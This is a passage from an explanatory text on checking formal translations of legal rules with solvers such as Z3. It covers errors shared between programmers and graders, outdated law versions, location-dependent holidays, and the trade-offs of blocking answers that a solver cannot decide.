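If two translations share a mistake, Z3 will prove them equivalent, so finding the mistake requires evidence from outside the formulas. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, points out that researchers usually grade legal programs, including generated Catala code, against answers written by someone who read the same law. A program can then score well by repeating that person's misreading.

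Bae instead used 10,901 statements from the annual reports of Korean companies, each recording whether the company counted as a small or medium-sized enterprise that year. The definition changed in 2015, but a transitional clause outside the main text of the law let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Without the clause, Bae's program agreed with 83% to 86% of the reports for 2015 to 2017. Adding the clause and a rule that companies can use the ordinary grace period only once raised agreement to between 89% and 90%.

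The clause also has a disputed sentence, which may or may not allow these companies the ordinary three-year grace period after March 2018. Bae's program assumes that it does not. The two readings give different results for 189 of the annual statements, of which 130 support Bae's reading and 59 support the alternative. Such records show how companies applied the law, which is useful evidence but does not settle what the law requires.

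A translation can also be accurate but use the wrong version of the law. In a second test, Bae used 2,000 synthetic US tax returns and found that applying the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of them. Checking for contradictions would not catch this error, because the previous year's law is consistent. The program has to record when each version applies, and someone has to keep that record current.

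Wrong facts are just as hard to detect. A one-month repayment period that starts with a notice received on 6 December 2025 ends on 6 January 2026, which is a public holiday in Bavaria but not in Berlin. If the repayment is due in Bavaria, the deadline moves to 7 January. A system that records the wrong location will calculate the wrong deadline even if its formula is correct.

A similar mistake is easy to make in the CalFresh case. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's example uses an income limit of $2,082, which the hearing decision gives for households in a special category. The ordinary limit was $1,354. The applicant's income was above both, so the verdict is the same, but for a household with an income of $1,800 it would depend on which limit was used.

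People can find some of these errors by testing a formula on worked examples from legal commentaries. Heydari and Leowald also suggest generating many test cases automatically and printing the code beside the statute so that lawyers can review it paragraph by paragraph. These measures only narrow the specification gap, because each generated test case still needs a known correct answer and the reviewing lawyer may share the programmer's misreading.

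### What a solver guarantees at run time

The second grade of assurance uses a sound solver to check each answer before release. This guarantees that every released answer satisfies the formula for the facts the system was given. *Position* (2026) argues for this arrangement and points out that the guarantee becomes only probabilistic if a learned judge replaces the solver.

In Heydari and Leowald's design, a language model writes the explanation after the check, so the guarantee does not cover the explanation. The model could cite the wrong section for a correct deadline of 10 April, or state a different date. Inserting the verified date into the letter automatically would prevent a wrong date but not a wrong citation.

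Designers also have to decide what to do with answers that the solver can neither prove nor refute. Blocking only answers that contradict the formula lets unsupported answers through. Releasing only answers that follow from the formula is safer, but it blocks many correct answers when the formula omits something that a person would take for granted. For example, a lawyer with a calendar can work out that "repay within one month" means a deadline of 2 March, but a solver can do so only if the formula includes the fact that 28 February 2026 is a Saturday.

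*Know Your Limits* (2026) found this pattern when it compared ways of deciding whether one legal statement follows from another. Language models working alone often labeled a conclusion as following from the text when the text did not settle it. Z3 was the most conservative method and left a substantial share of cases undecided for lack of information. Blocking every undecided case would prevent many unsupported claims but also some answers that a lawyer would accept. FormaFin's check on loan clauses also rejected some correct answers.

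A system can avoid some refusals by testing whether the missing information matters. If it does not know where a repayment is due, it can calculate the deadline for every German state. For most dates, the deadline is the same in every state, and the system can release it. For a period that ends on 6 January, the deadlines can differ, so the system can ask for the place or recommend paying by the earliest deadline, which is safe in every state.

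Other refusals need a person to take over, and the delay can do harm. As with AgentLTL's gates, stopping an agent partway can leave required steps undone. A bank can usually hold back a doubtful loan offer for a day, but if a welfare office holds back a food assistance decision, the applicant may go without food until someone reviews the case.
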